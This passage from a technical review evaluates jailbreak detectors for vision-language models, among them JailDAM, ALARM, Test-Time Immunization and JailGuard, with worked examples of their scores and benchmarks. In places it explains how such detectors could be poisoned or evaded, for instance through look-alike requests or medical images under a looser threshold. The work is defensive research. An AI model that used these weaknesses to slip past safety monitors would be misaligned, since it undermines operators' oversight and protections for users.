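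Images cause another problem because of the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. If JailDAM subtracts phrases from an image's embedding, most of what remains may be what distinguishes images from text. Based on the averages in the SpLiCE study, the new entry's dot product with an unrelated photograph would be about 0.3, far higher than a typical phrase's. The entry would therefore resemble almost any image, harmful or not. Separate banks for text and images wouldn't prevent this, because the image bank would also start out with phrases.

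### How an update affects harmless inputs

The autoencoder learned the similarity patterns that harmless inputs produce with the original bank. Each replacement changes one number in that pattern directly and shifts the others slightly, because the softmax weights must add up to 1. JailDAM does not retrain the autoencoder during use.

In the three-phrase example from the previous section, a holiday photograph had weights of (0.41, 0.31, 0.28) and an error of about 0.00007. Suppose JailDAM replaces "racial slurs" with a residual that gets half as much weight before the softmax rescales the list. The photograph's weights become (0.48, 0.36, 0.16). If the autoencoder still returns (0.40, 0.32, 0.28), the error rises to about 0.007, which is roughly a hundred times higher and more than half the error for the banknotes on the printing press. One replacement has a much smaller effect in a bank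 of 520 phrases, but the effects can accumulate. An operator who set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless inputs could then see many more false alarms, even if the traffic stayed the same.

It's also unclear whether JailDAM scores an input before or after that input changes the bank. In the paper's formal definition, scoring comes first, but the later description of detection starts with the updated bank. If the update comes first, an input can affect its own score.

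### The evidence that updating helps

Nian and colleagues compared JailDAM with and without updates on their three collections of attacks. The table shows the AUROC in each case, and the last column shows the main results from the same paper.

| Attacks | Without updates | With updates | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.904 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| FigStep | 0.838 | 0.945 | 0.961 |
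| JailBreakV-28K | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.947 |

Updating the detector raised AUROC on all three and raised AUPRC by about 0.08 on average, so the updates helped in this test despite the problems described above. But on JailBreakV-28K, the unexplained gap between the last two columns is 0.073, more than three times the gain from updating. The largest gain was on FigStep, which apparently supplied only about 50 attacks. The paper reports one value per condition, although an adaptive detector's score can change with the order of the inputs.

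The mix of inputs also favours updating, because about 71% of the test inputs were attacks, while Hua and colleagues note that real traffic is mostly harmless. Running each collection separately against the harmless questions would give attack shares from about 19% for FigStep to 60% for MM-SafetyBench.

The proportion of attacks in the input determines what enters the bank. Suppose the trigger fires for 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless inputs. If 71% of inputs are attacks, about 98% of the updates come from attacks. If only one input in a thousand is an attack, about 98% come from harmless inputs, and the same trigger would fill the bank of "harmful concepts" mostly with leftovers from ordinary requests. A convincing test would use a long stream with few attacks and report the false positive rate at several points, but Nian and colleagues report no such test.

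### Order and drift

The order of the inputs can affect how a detector adapts. If a cache keeps only the most confident predictions, new predictions find it harder to enter as the cache fills with confident ones. *Towards Purified Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that later images rarely entered such a cache, so it gradually stopped adapting. The paper addresses this by multiplying each entry's entropy by a factor that grows with the entry's time in the cache. Older entries then count as less certain, so new ones can replace them.

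JailDAM has no such competition between old and new entries, because each new residual replaces the least-used phrase. A burst of similar requests, such as students in a class asking about the same historical atrocity, could therefore change several entries quickly.

A contaminated memory can sometimes recover. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) filled each class's memory with 16 stored images and deliberately made 70% to 100% of them wrong. The share of correct entries rose steadily as new images arrived, even when every entry was wrong at the start. But the errors were random, and an attacker would choose them more carefully. JailDAM is also less able to recover, because it doesn't check whether a new entry is harmful and keeps no copy of the original phrases to compare it with.

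### Deliberate poisoning

Anyone who can send inputs to an adaptive detector can also influence how it changes. In a poisoning attack, someone sends inputs designed to make the system perform worse on later inputs. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) tested such attacks on four adaptation methods that update parameters. A low proportion of poisoned inputs significantly reduced accuracy, even though the attacker could not control where they appeared in the stream. Models that had first adapted to clean inputs were still vulnerable.

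Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies assumed attackers had unrealistic knowledge, such as access to other users' harmless inputs. Under more realistic conditions, they found adaptive methods more robust to existing attacks than researchers had believed. But they also designed a stronger attack that works without those inputs.

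*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a poisoning attack that causes errors only on inputs with a chosen trigger. The system behaves normally on everything else, so an operator who monitors overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. *MedBN* (2024) found that earlier defences against poisoning had limited effect, and proposed one that works with most adaptive methods.

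All four studies concern systems that update parameters, so their numbers don't apply to a concept bank. JailDAM shares the underlying weakness, though, because it also learns from untrusted inputs. Under the high-similarity rule, an attacker could trigger repeated replacements by sending harmless requests that strongly resemble a forbidden subject. The attacker might want to remove useful phrases, or to cause so many false alarms that the operator raises the threshold. The damage would depend on how JailDAM handles its usage counts, since repeatedly overwriting the same entry would do little harm. Nian and colleagues did not test poisoning.

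### Safeguards

A detector can hold new examples back before it learns from them. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a jailbreak detector for language models that first puts new examples in a short-term memory, which it does not search. Only novel attacks and high-quality examples move to the long-term memory. The detector also keeps a bank of harmless examples, which reduces false alarms. It is a white-box method because it stores hidden states, but a black-box detector could hold back CLIP embeddings in the same way.

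A detector can also limit the influence of any single input. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) accumulates knowledge from past images in class prototypes instead of storing each image. A single bad input should then matter less, although many bad inputs could still shift a prototype. For JailDAM, a simpler precaution would be to keep GPT-4o's phrases fixed and reserve a few extra positions for residuals. The operator could also measure the false positive rate on a fixed set of harmless inputs after each group of updates and restore the old bank if the rate rises.

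Labelling a few examples may work better than any of these measures. Hua and colleagues tested their white-box detectors on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The detectors failed without training examples of these attacks, but 5 to 10 labelled examples greatly improved detection, and precision on the original data remained reliable. An operator who reviews flagged inputs could collect that many quickly if the detector flags at least some of the new attacks. Hua and colleagues' detectors use the model's hidden states, so it isn't clear that so few examples would be enough for a detector that uses CLIP.

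### ALARM: learning from the easy cases

*From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (Lang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ALARM, a detector of harmful memes that needs no human labels and adapts by writing rules in ordinary language. It is based on the idea that memes that express a prejudice openly can help a model recognise those that only hint at it.

ALARM first uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open VLM, to classify each meme in a collection as harmful or harmless. It keeps the 20% of memes with the most confident classifications and uses those classifications as labels. It then uses CLIP to pair each meme labeled harmful with the most similar meme labeled harmless, and vice versa. The VLM then describes both memes in each pair and explains why only one is harmful.

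The VLM builds a list of at most 15 rules from these explanations. For each explanation, it can add, edit, upvote or downvote a rule. A new rule starts with two points and is removed when its score reaches zero. One rule concerns memes that associate a group with negative traits. ALARM includes the finished list in the prompt when it asks the VLM about the harder memes.

The resulting accuracy was 75.8% on Facebook's Hateful Memes, 81.3% on a collection about misogyny and 79.2% on a collection of Chinese memes. This was 2.6 to 5.1 points higher than the same VLM achieved with 50 labelled examples in its prompt. On Hateful Memes, ALARM also slightly outperformed the best method trained on thousands of labels, which reached 75.6%, but the difference amounts to one meme because the test has only 500.

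The quality of the initial cases affected accuracy. When Lang and colleagues had the VLM label a random 20% of the memes, accuracy fell by 5.0 points on Hateful Memes, 1.4 on the misogyny collection and 3.8 on the Chinese one. JailDAM's trigger similarly selects inputs, but the paper has no comparable test of its selections.

A person can read ALARM's rules and delete a bad one, whereas a residual in JailDAM's bank is just a list of numbers. But ALARM needs a collection of memes to rank before it can write any rules, and in the main experiments it wrote them from the training sets. In a separate test, it learned from unlabelled memes in the test set and outperformed two rivals that used labels from a different dataset. Between 32% and 50% of the memes in the three collections are harmful, but in ordinary traffic the most confident 20% might contain hardly any harmful cases to learn from.

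### Test-Time Immunization: retraining the protected model

*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the protected model as well as the detector. After the model answers, the method, TIM, appends a specially trained token to the text. A small classifier uses the hidden state at that token to predict whether the answer is harmful. If it is, TIM trains the model to refuse the request, mixing in ordinary questions so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. TIM also trains the classifier further on the case.

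In the published algorithm, the user still receives the harmful answer that triggered the training. TIM therefore protects the model only against later attempts, unless the operator also withholds flagged answers.

In the tests, TIM adapted after few attack attempts. Without a defence, every FigStep attack succeeded against a version of LLaVA with 7 billion parameters. With TIM, 1.4% succeeded overall and none in the second half of the test. On MM-SafetyBench, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 1.0%, while refusals of normal requests rose from 0.2% to 2.3%. Half of the inputs were attacks, but Yu and colleagues report stable results with other proportions. They counted an attack as successful whenever the answer did not begin with a standard refusal. The classifier's training data included plain harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, so that benchmark was not entirely new to it.

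TIM addresses the mismatch that JailDAM does not resolve. Its classifier reads a middle layer of the model, and the retraining changes only later layers, so learning to refuse does not alter the classifier's input. A variant that read the last layer refused 10.7% of normal requests in the MM-SafetyBench test. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the retraining, which disturbed the classifier and led it to treat more normal requests as attacks. Those requests then became training examples for further refusals.

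The order of attacks caused few problems. When FigStep attacks came first, then MM-SafetyBench and then FigStep again, the success rates were 1.4%, 6.6% and 0%, so adapting to the second kind of attack had not weakened the model's refusal of the first. But training on one kind of attack did not always protect against another. After training on FigStep alone, with further updates switched off, the model still answered 84.3% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks. TIM therefore has to keep adapting, and a few attacks of each new kind may succeed before it does. Only operators who can read the protected model's hidden states and change its weights can use TIM.

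## Does the detector mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for harmful ones?

JailDAM trains only on harmless inputs, so it may mistake unfamiliar kinds of harmless input for attacks. Hua and colleagues found that its average error was slightly higher on harmless medical images than on real attacks. Its AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706 when the test included unfamiliar harmless inputs.

Nian and colleagues saw few false alarms when they tested JailDAM-D, a defence that tells the protected model to refuse any input JailDAM flags. Depending on the model and the attack, between 97.5% and 99.1% of the refused inputs were attacks. But all the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet and were of a kind familiar to the detector, so the test did not measure how JailDAM-D treats other kinds.

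### Distance and the likelihood ratio

A one-class detector measures how far an input lies from known harmless data. Hua and colleagues argue that a detector should instead compare how likely the input is among harmful inputs with how likely it is among harmless ones:

Λ(x) = p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless).

This quantity is the likelihood ratio. If an operator accepts a false positive rate of 5%, no rule within that limit catches more harmful inputs than flagging the inputs with the highest ratios, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

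For example, suppose a detector takes a single measurement x of each input. Harmless inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and harmful ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A distance rule flags everything more than 1.96 from 0 in either direction, and so flags 5% of harmless inputs. The likelihood ratio, exp(2x − 2), rises with x, so a ratio rule with the same false positive rate flags everything above 1.645. The table shows the share of each group that each rule flags, including two groups that appear only after the operator has set the thresholds.

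| Inputs | Distance rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless inputs, centred on 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Known harmful inputs, centred on 2 | 52% | 64% |
| New inputs, centred on −3 | 85% | almost 0% |
| New inputs, centred on 3 | 85% | 91% |

The distance rule catches fewer harmful inputs because half of its false alarms are on the left, where there are almost no harmful inputs. For example, it flags an input at x = −2.5, even though a harmless input is about 1,100 times as likely as a harmful one to fall there.

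The ratio rule is far better if the new inputs at −3 are harmless, but if they are a new kind of attack, it misses nearly all of them, while the distance rule catches 85%. Harmless new inputs at 3 cause false alarms under both rules, and slightly more under the ratio rule. Knowledge of harmful inputs therefore helps only with unfamiliar inputs that do not resemble known harmful ones. The lemma guarantees the best result only for the two distributions in the ratio, and attackers can change one of them.

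The distance rule would be justified if harmful inputs were equally likely everywhere. The numerator of the ratio would then be constant, so the ratio would be highest for the inputs that are rarest among harmless ones. An operator who knows nothing about future attacks might reasonably assume this. But an operator with a written policy knows more, because the policy lists the subjects that attacks will probably concern.

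JailDAM's bank contains some of this knowledge, since every number it gives the autoencoder is a weight for a harmful phrase. But the autoencoder's error squares each difference, so, as with the distance rule, an unusually low weight for "racial slurs" raises the error as much as an unusually high one. An error that counted only unusually high weights might come closer to the ratio rule without any harmful examples, but Nian and colleagues did not report testing one.

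### Two simple detectors on JailDAM's setup

Hua and colleagues tested how demanding JailDAM's original evaluation was by trying two standard one-class methods on nearly the same data. Both methods trained on 414 harmless inputs, or 80% of MM-Vet-v2, the newer version of MM-Vet. The remaining inputs, about 103, were the harmless part of the test. The attacks came from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, as before. Hua and colleagues describe the 80/20 split as JailDAM's protocol, although Nian and colleagues' paper does not mention it.

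The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector stores the embeddings of the harmless training inputs and measures how far a new embedding is from the three closest stored ones.

The other detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. It computes the average harmless embedding μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The distance of a new embedding z is

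D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

A difference from the average harmless input increases the distance more in directions where harmless inputs vary little. Suppose embeddings have two independent entries, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 among harmless inputs. An input that differs from the average by 2 in only the first entry has a distance of 1, while one that differs by 2 in only the second has a distance of 4.

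If harmless embeddings follow a normal distribution, D² equals −2 log p(z | harmless) plus a constant. The detector therefore estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio p(z | harmful) / p(z | harmless).

Hua and colleagues ran each method on the hidden states of LLaVA, which makes the detector white-box, and on embeddings from FLAVA, which makes it black-box. FLAVA is a separate open model that can represent a text alone, or an image and a text together, in a single embedding. The table gives the AUROC on each set of attacks.

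| Detector | Overall | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, LLaVA hidden states | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| kNN, LLaVA hidden states | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis, FLAVA | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| kNN, FLAVA | 0.887 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| JailDAM | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.947 |

The black-box Mahalanobis detector has a higher overall AUROC than JailDAM, even though it has no concept bank, autoencoder or updates. The result depends on how the detector measures distance, because kNN on the same embeddings does clearly worse than JailDAM.

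The overall comparison is not quite like for like. All of JailDAM's AUROCs in this table except the one for MM-SafetyBench match Nian and colleagues' published figures, so Hua and colleagues probably copied them. Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM with 218 harmless inputs from the older MM-Vet. On MM-SafetyBench, where Hua and colleagues ran JailDAM themselves, the black-box Mahalanobis detector's AUROC is 0.057 higher.

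A high score on this setup is therefore weak evidence for JailDAM's particular design. Hua and colleagues also plotted LLaVA's hidden states in two dimensions, and the MM-Vet inputs and the attacks formed distinct groups. When they added more datasets, harmless and harmful inputs overlapped heavily. But the plots capture only 22% to 27% of the variation in the hidden states, so inputs that overlap there may still be far apart in other dimensions.

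### Adding medical images

For a harder test, Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM's autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet and tested it in two situations. In the first, the harmless inputs were the rest of MM-Vet, and the second added questions about radiology images from VQA-RAD and text-only instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks for language models. The attacks came from MM-SafetyBench.

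| | MM-Vet only | With unfamiliar harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| AUPRC | 0.980 | 0.607 |
| Precision | 0.949 | 0.569 |
| Recall | 0.976 | 0.945 |

For every 100 attacks it caught, JailDAM flagged about 5 harmless inputs in the first test and about 76 in the second. Part of this increase comes from the larger number of harmless inputs in the second test. Hua and colleagues don't give the number of inputs in each group, so precision and recall aren't enough to calculate the false positive rates.

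The AUROC does set a minimum for the false positive rate, though. If that rate is f, then 1 − f of the harmless inputs score below the threshold, while 94.5% of attacks score above it. The pairs formed from these inputs and attacks alone contribute (1 − f) × 0.945 to the AUROC. Since the total is only 0.706, f must be at least 25%. The same calculation for the first test gives a minimum of 6.5%. The true rates could be much higher, but 25% is already too high for most services.

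Recall fell from 0.976 to 0.945 between the two tests, although Hua and colleagues used the same trained autoencoder in both. New harmless inputs cannot change how many attacks lie above a fixed threshold, so either the threshold or the sample of attacks must have changed. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so its fall is better evidence than the fall in precision.

Medical images were the main problem. The autoencoder's average error was 0.099 for MM-Vet, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical set, VQA-RAD. The Alpaca instructions were also unfamiliar but had low errors, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't always raise the error. Hua and colleagues attribute these low errors to the instructions' simplicity. But the autoencoder may give a low error to any input without an image, in which case harmful text requests would go undetected too. This test can't settle that, because all its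 attacks had images.

The size of the drop also depends on the share of medical inputs in the test. The AUROC against a mixture of harmless groups is the average of the AUROCs against each group, weighted by group size. Suppose JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.45 against the medical questions and 0.92 against everything else. The overall AUROC would be 0.706 if about 46% of the harmless inputs were medical, and 0.87 if 10% were. The 0.706 figure therefore would not carry over to a service that rarely receives medical images. On a service that handles mostly scans, JailDAM trained on MM-Vet would perform close to chance.

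VQA-RAD is also an awkward choice of harmless data for JailDAM, whose policy forbids health consultation. If the bank contains phrases about health, JailDAM may flag questions about a patient's scan partly because of that policy. Photographs of machinery or pages of sheet music would have been a cleaner test of unfamiliarity.

### The mixed benchmark

Hua and colleagues also built a larger benchmark that mixes text-only inputs with image-text pairs. Its harmless test inputs all come from collections not in the training data.

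| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Alpaca (500), OpenAssistant (282), MM-Vet (218) | AdvBench (300), DAN (150), JailBreakV-28K (550) |
| Test | XSTest (250), FigTxt (300), VizWiz (450) | XSTest (200), FigTxt (350), VAE (200), JailBreakV-28K (150) |

OpenAssistant consists of conversations with assistants, and DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts shared online. VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind users, and VAE is a perturbation-based attack. FigTxt and XSTest are text-only. XSTest includes both harmless requests that sound dangerous and truly harmful ones. Hua and colleagues give an example of a similar contrast, in which one user wants to snipe the best deals in an online shop and another wants to snipe a person there. A detector that reacts only to the topic or to alarming words will do badly on such requests.

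The benchmark also holds back one type of attack. A detector trains on two of the attack types in JailBreakV-28K, text jailbreaks and images related to a harmful query. The test includes only a third type from that dataset, FigStep. But FigStep makes up only 150 of the 900 harmful test inputs, and 550 are text without an image. The overall score therefore depends more on detecting harmful text than on detecting new image attacks.

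Hua and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of harmless and harmful inputs. The test inputs they list add up to 1,000 harmless and 900 harmful, but the accuracies they report for these detectors are consistent with an equal split.

They tested JailDAM in two forms. The original form trains one autoencoder on harmless inputs. The other, JailDAM-RCS, adds a second autoencoder that trains on harmful inputs, and its score is

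s(x) = E_harmless(x) − E_harmful(x),

where each E is the reconstruction error of one autoencoder. Suppose a medical scan has errors of 0.17 and 0.18, and an attack has errors of 0.16 and 0.06. The original JailDAM would rate the scan as slightly more suspicious. JailDAM-RCS gives the scan a score of −0.01 and the attack a score of 0.10, because only the attack looks familiar to the second autoencoder. The difference between the errors thus serves as a rough substitute for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

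The comparison also includes two simple classifiers that use FLAVA embeddings. K-means groups inputs with similar embeddings, and logistic regression learns a weight for each entry of the embedding from labelled examples.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, original form | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM-RCS | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| K-means on FLAVA | 97.4% | 72.9% | 0.598 |
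| Logistic regression on FLAVA | 37.6% | 18.0% | 0.617 |

JailGuard, which needs only the protected model's answers, had an AUROC of 0.778 with LLaVA and 0.440 with Qwen2.5-VL. The best white-box method reached 0.986.

Harmful examples improve JailDAM's AUROC by 0.126. But Hua and colleagues present the second autoencoder mainly as a way to stop false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs, and at the reported thresholds the false positive rate fell by less than three percentage points. Most of the gain was in recall. A stricter threshold could trade some of that recall for fewer false alarms, but they do not report the false positive rate at matched recall. They also do not report how JailDAM-RCS performs on the medical images, where the original JailDAM failed most clearly.

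Logistic regression on FLAVA embeddings ranked inputs only slightly better than chance, even though it was trained on labelled harmful examples. A Mahalanobis distance on the same kind of embeddings scored 0.977 on JailDAM's own setup, so the new mixed benchmark is evidently much harder. It is unclear how much harder, because the classifiers differ and the paper gives no Mahalanobis result on FLAVA for the mixed benchmark.

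A shortcut in the training data may have contributed. About 72% of the training inputs with images are harmful, compared with 37% of those without, so a classifier could learn to treat an image as a sign of harm. In the test, only 44% of the inputs with images are harmful, and relying on images this way would make the classifier slightly worse than chance.

Hua and colleagues' conclusion that detection requires the protected model's internal values is stronger than the FLAVA results support. JailDAM-RCS is black-box and scores 0.915, well above the FLAVA classifiers and above the best scores of the white-box methods GradSafe (0.802) and HiddenDetect (0.901) across three protected models. The benchmark comparison also includes no separately trained guard model.

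### Which version of JailDAM did they test?

Hua and colleagues say that their original form "faithfully reproduces" JailDAM, but the description in their appendix differs from Nian and colleagues' method. Hua and colleagues' version joins CLIP's text and image embeddings into a list of 1,536 numbers and gives this list straight to the autoencoder. The description includes no phrases, similarities to phrases or updates. It also covers only two of the three announced variants, so a version with a bank may exist without appearing in the paper.

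On this reading, the AUROC of 0.789 is for an autoencoder on raw CLIP embeddings. The complete JailDAM could do better or worse. Similarities to harmful phrases might leave out much of what distinguishes a scan from a holiday photograph, which would reduce false alarms. But the scan might score as similar to phrases about health, which would increase false alarms.

About 78% of the harmless training inputs have no image, and Hua and colleagues also don't say what filled the image half of the list for them. If it was a constant, the autoencoder would have learned to reproduce that constant and would produce higher errors on any input with a real image.

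It's less clear which version they used for the medical images. In that part of the appendix, they write that the autoencoder reconstructs "attention features", Nian and colleagues' name for the weights over the phrases, but the errors seem too large for that. The text weights add up to 1, as do the image weights, so with M phrases, an autoencoder that always returned zeros would have a mean squared error of at most 1/M, or about 0.002 for 520 phrases. A trained autoencoder should do at least as well on familiar inputs, but the average error on MM-Vet was 0.099, about 50 times that limit.

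Raw CLIP embeddings would explain such errors, because an embedding with 512 entries and a length of about 10, as in Levi and Gilboa's measurements, has an average squared entry of about 0.2. But Hua and colleagues may instead have summed the squared errors or scaled the features, and only their code could show which explanation is right.

The first medical test may have used the detector without updates. Its AUROC of 0.913 is close to the 0.904 that Nian and colleagues reported on MM-SafetyBench without updates, but the two papers used different harmless samples, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Updates probably wouldn't have solved the problem anyway, because they change only the bank and can't train the autoencoder to treat radiology images as harmless.

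These doubts make the two tests less reliable as measurements of JailDAM itself. They matter less for the comparison between JailDAM and JailDAM-RCS, because both use the same embeddings and the same kind of autoencoder. That comparison shows that harmful examples improve a one-class detector on this benchmark, regardless of what the bank might have added.

### How a defender of one-class detection could reply

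A defender could first argue that an operator deploying the detector in a hospital would train it on the hospital's own inputs rather than on MM-Vet, so scans would be familiar. Hua and colleagues deliberately withhold such data from training, so their tests measure the harm from a mismatch and don't show how well JailDAM works after suitable training. A fairer test would add a hundred radiology questions to the training set, then measure the false positive rate on the rest.

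Training on a service's own traffic has limits, though. A new service has no traffic yet, and an established one can suddenly gain new kinds of users. Its records may also contain unnoticed attacks, which the autoencoder will learn to reconstruct if they are common. Training on scans would also make attacks that use medical images look more ordinary, so the proposed test should include some of these attacks.

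Recalibrating the threshold is easier because it needs only harmless inputs. Hua and colleagues recommend doing this for their own detectors, for example to keep the false positive rate below 1%.

Changing the threshold can't separate medical images from attacks if their error scores overlap. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves around their reported averages, 0.166 for medical images and 0.158 for attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.03, assumed here for illustration. A threshold that flags only 5% of the medical images would be about 0.215 and would catch only about 3% of the attacks. The operator could apply a higher threshold only to medical inputs, which would keep other traffic well protected, but attackers could then exploit that threshold by including medical images in their attacks.

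The third reply is to relax the ban on harmful data and add a few examples. As the previous section described, Hua and colleagues' white-box detectors learned to recognise multi-turn attacks from 5 to 10 labelled examples. Without any, accuracy on these attacks was 11.2% in the case they discuss. They attribute this failure to the detector having no model of harm, so that it could only run a one-class test. But the detector had already trained on other kinds of harmful input, so its failure shows the weakness of the ratio rule in the earlier table, which misses attacks that don't resemble known harm.

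Hua and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why so few examples are enough. According to their lemma, the number of examples n needed for each kind of attack satisfies

n ≥ C × (r + 1)/ε² × log(2K/δ).

Here r is roughly the number of directions in which examples of that attack vary, ε is the acceptable error in the score, K is the number of kinds of attack, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and C is an unknown constant. For r = 2, ε = 0.5, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the result is about 44C.

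They then suggest that C lies between 0.1 and 0.3, because those values match the 5 to 15 examples at which performance levelled off in their experiment, so the formula doesn't independently predict the number of examples needed. The proof sketch raises another doubt, because its error in estimating an attack's average position grows with all 256 dimensions of the detector's features, while the lemma contains only the much smaller r. The evidence for learning from a few examples is therefore the experiment itself, which tested detectors that read hidden states on one collection of multi-turn attacks.

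The JailDAM-RCS results don't show that a black-box detector would work with only five harmful examples. Its second autoencoder was trained on 1,000 harmful inputs, and an autoencoder can't learn much from five. A kNN score might suit the task better, because it could compare a new input's CLIP embedding directly with those of a few stored attacks and of the operator's own harmless inputs. Hua and colleagues did not test this combination.

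## Can an attack be recognised by how it reacts to small changes?

JailDAM judges an input without changing it, while another group of black-box methods changes the input, or passes it through a second model, and measures the effect. JailGuard checks whether the protected model's answers stay the same when the input changes slightly. CIDER removes noise from the image and checks whether the image still matches the text as closely as before. MirrorCheck generates a new image from the protected model's description of the original and compares the two.

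In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rely on the assumption that attacks are fragile. They argue that attackers need elaborate templates, or long searches for tiny modifications, to get past a model's safety training. A small change can undo this work and make the model refuse. An ordinary question doesn't depend on such details. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after slight blurring, so the answer should stay roughly the same.

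### How JailGuard compares answers

JailGuard makes eight altered copies of each input and sends them all to the protected model. For images, it randomly chooses whether to blur each copy (45% of the time), rotate it by up to 180 degrees (34%), or reduce its number of colour levels (21%). For text, it inserts punctuation, inserts a marker string (mostly into sentences full of repeated words), or translates the text into another language and back.

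JailGuard then represents each answer by the average of its word vectors, which are ready-made lists of numbers for individual words. It computes the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ between every two answers i and j. Each answer now has a row of eight similarities, including a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing the row by its sum gives eight shares that add up to 1:

Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / Σₘ Sᵢₘ.

To compare two rows, JailGuard uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

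Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) × log(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)).

The divergence is 0 when the rows have identical shares and grows as the shares differ more. JailGuard flags the input if any divergence reaches 0.025 for images or 0.02 for text.

Suppose there are only three copies. The model gives harmful instructions in answers 1 and 2, which have a similarity of 0.9, and refuses in answer 3, which has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the others.

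| | Similarities | Sum | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1, 0.9, 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.417, 0.375, 0.208 |
| Answer 2 | 0.9, 1, 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.375, 0.417, 0.208 |
| Answer 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.0 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.500 |

The largest divergence is between answer 3 and either of the others:

D₃₁ = 0.25 × log(0.25/0.417) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.375) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.208) ≈ 0.21.

This is about eight times the image threshold, so JailGuard flags the input. If the model had complied all three times and each pair of answers had a similarity of 0.9, the largest divergence would be 0.004, and JailGuard would miss the attack.

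Three refusals would also resemble each other and give a low divergence. JailGuard therefore flags an input if every answer contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", regardless of the divergence.

### JailGuard's own test

Zhang and colleagues tested the image version of JailGuard on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, with 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs. Half of the attacks were perturbation-based, and the other half were images from MM-SafetyBench with written text. JailGuard caught 88.3% of the attacks with a precision of 74.0%. At that precision, it would have flagged about 124 of the harmless inputs, a false positive rate of 21%. The better of two rival methods, which asks the protected model whether the content is harmful, caught 34.0% of the attacks.

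Even these figures may be optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues reported results on their whole dataset, including the 70% they had used to choose the detector's thresholds and mix of alterations.

More copies catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of copies from 2 to 32, recall on images rose from 60% to 100%, but accuracy was usually highest with 6 to 14 copies. Each extra copy is another chance for a harmless question to get an unusual answer. For example, when the question was which pole Antarctica is at, most answers used similar wording, but a few expressed the same fact very differently and pushed the divergence to 0.11. Requests for ideas are even harder, because a user who wants names for a Telegram group will get different suggestions each time, even if nobody alters the request.

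JailGuard measures variation in the answers, whatever causes it. An operator could estimate the normal variation by sending the unaltered request several times, then count only the variation beyond that. But this would require more queries, which are already the method's main overhead.

### Is JailGuard black-box?

JailGuard uses only the protected model's answers, yet Nian and colleagues class it as incompatible with black-box use. They may have wanted a detector that works without the protected model, and JailGuard can't classify an input until that model has answered all the altered copies of it. Zhang and colleagues also write that JailGuard should have access to the model's underlying interface, which could suggest that it needs the model's internal values.

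It needs that interface only to send the eight copies as one batch, which saves time. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues simulated the batch by calling the system's ordinary interface repeatedly. Their text tests used GPT-3.5, a proprietary model whose weights and hidden states they could not read.

Nian and colleagues also classify JailGuard as needing harmful data, and that claim is easier to defend. JailGuard trains no network, but its thresholds and mix of alterations were tuned on labelled attacks. Zhang and colleagues recommend retuning these settings for each system, which an operator without attack examples could not do in the same way.

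### Attacks that survive the changes

JailGuard can detect an attack through divergence only if the protected model's answers change when the input is altered slightly, so its performance depends heavily on that model. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested it on perturbation-based attacks with five models. It caught 94.0% of the attacks with GPT-4V, 77.5% with Qwen-VL, 69.5% with MiniGPT-4, 39.5% with LLaVA and 32.3% with InstructBLIP.

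Xu and colleagues attribute these differences to safety training, because a well-trained model is more likely to refuse some of the copies. Safety training can't be the whole explanation, since few of the attacks succeeded against InstructBLIP even without a detector. Many of the attacks that JailGuard missed on that model would therefore have failed anyway.

JailGuard's performance also varied with the model in the test by Hua and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.778 with LLaVA and 0.440 with Qwen2.5-VL. At the chosen thresholds, it caught 86.0% of attacks and flagged 35.3% of harmless inputs with LLaVA, compared with 64.1% and 51.9% with Qwen2.5-VL.

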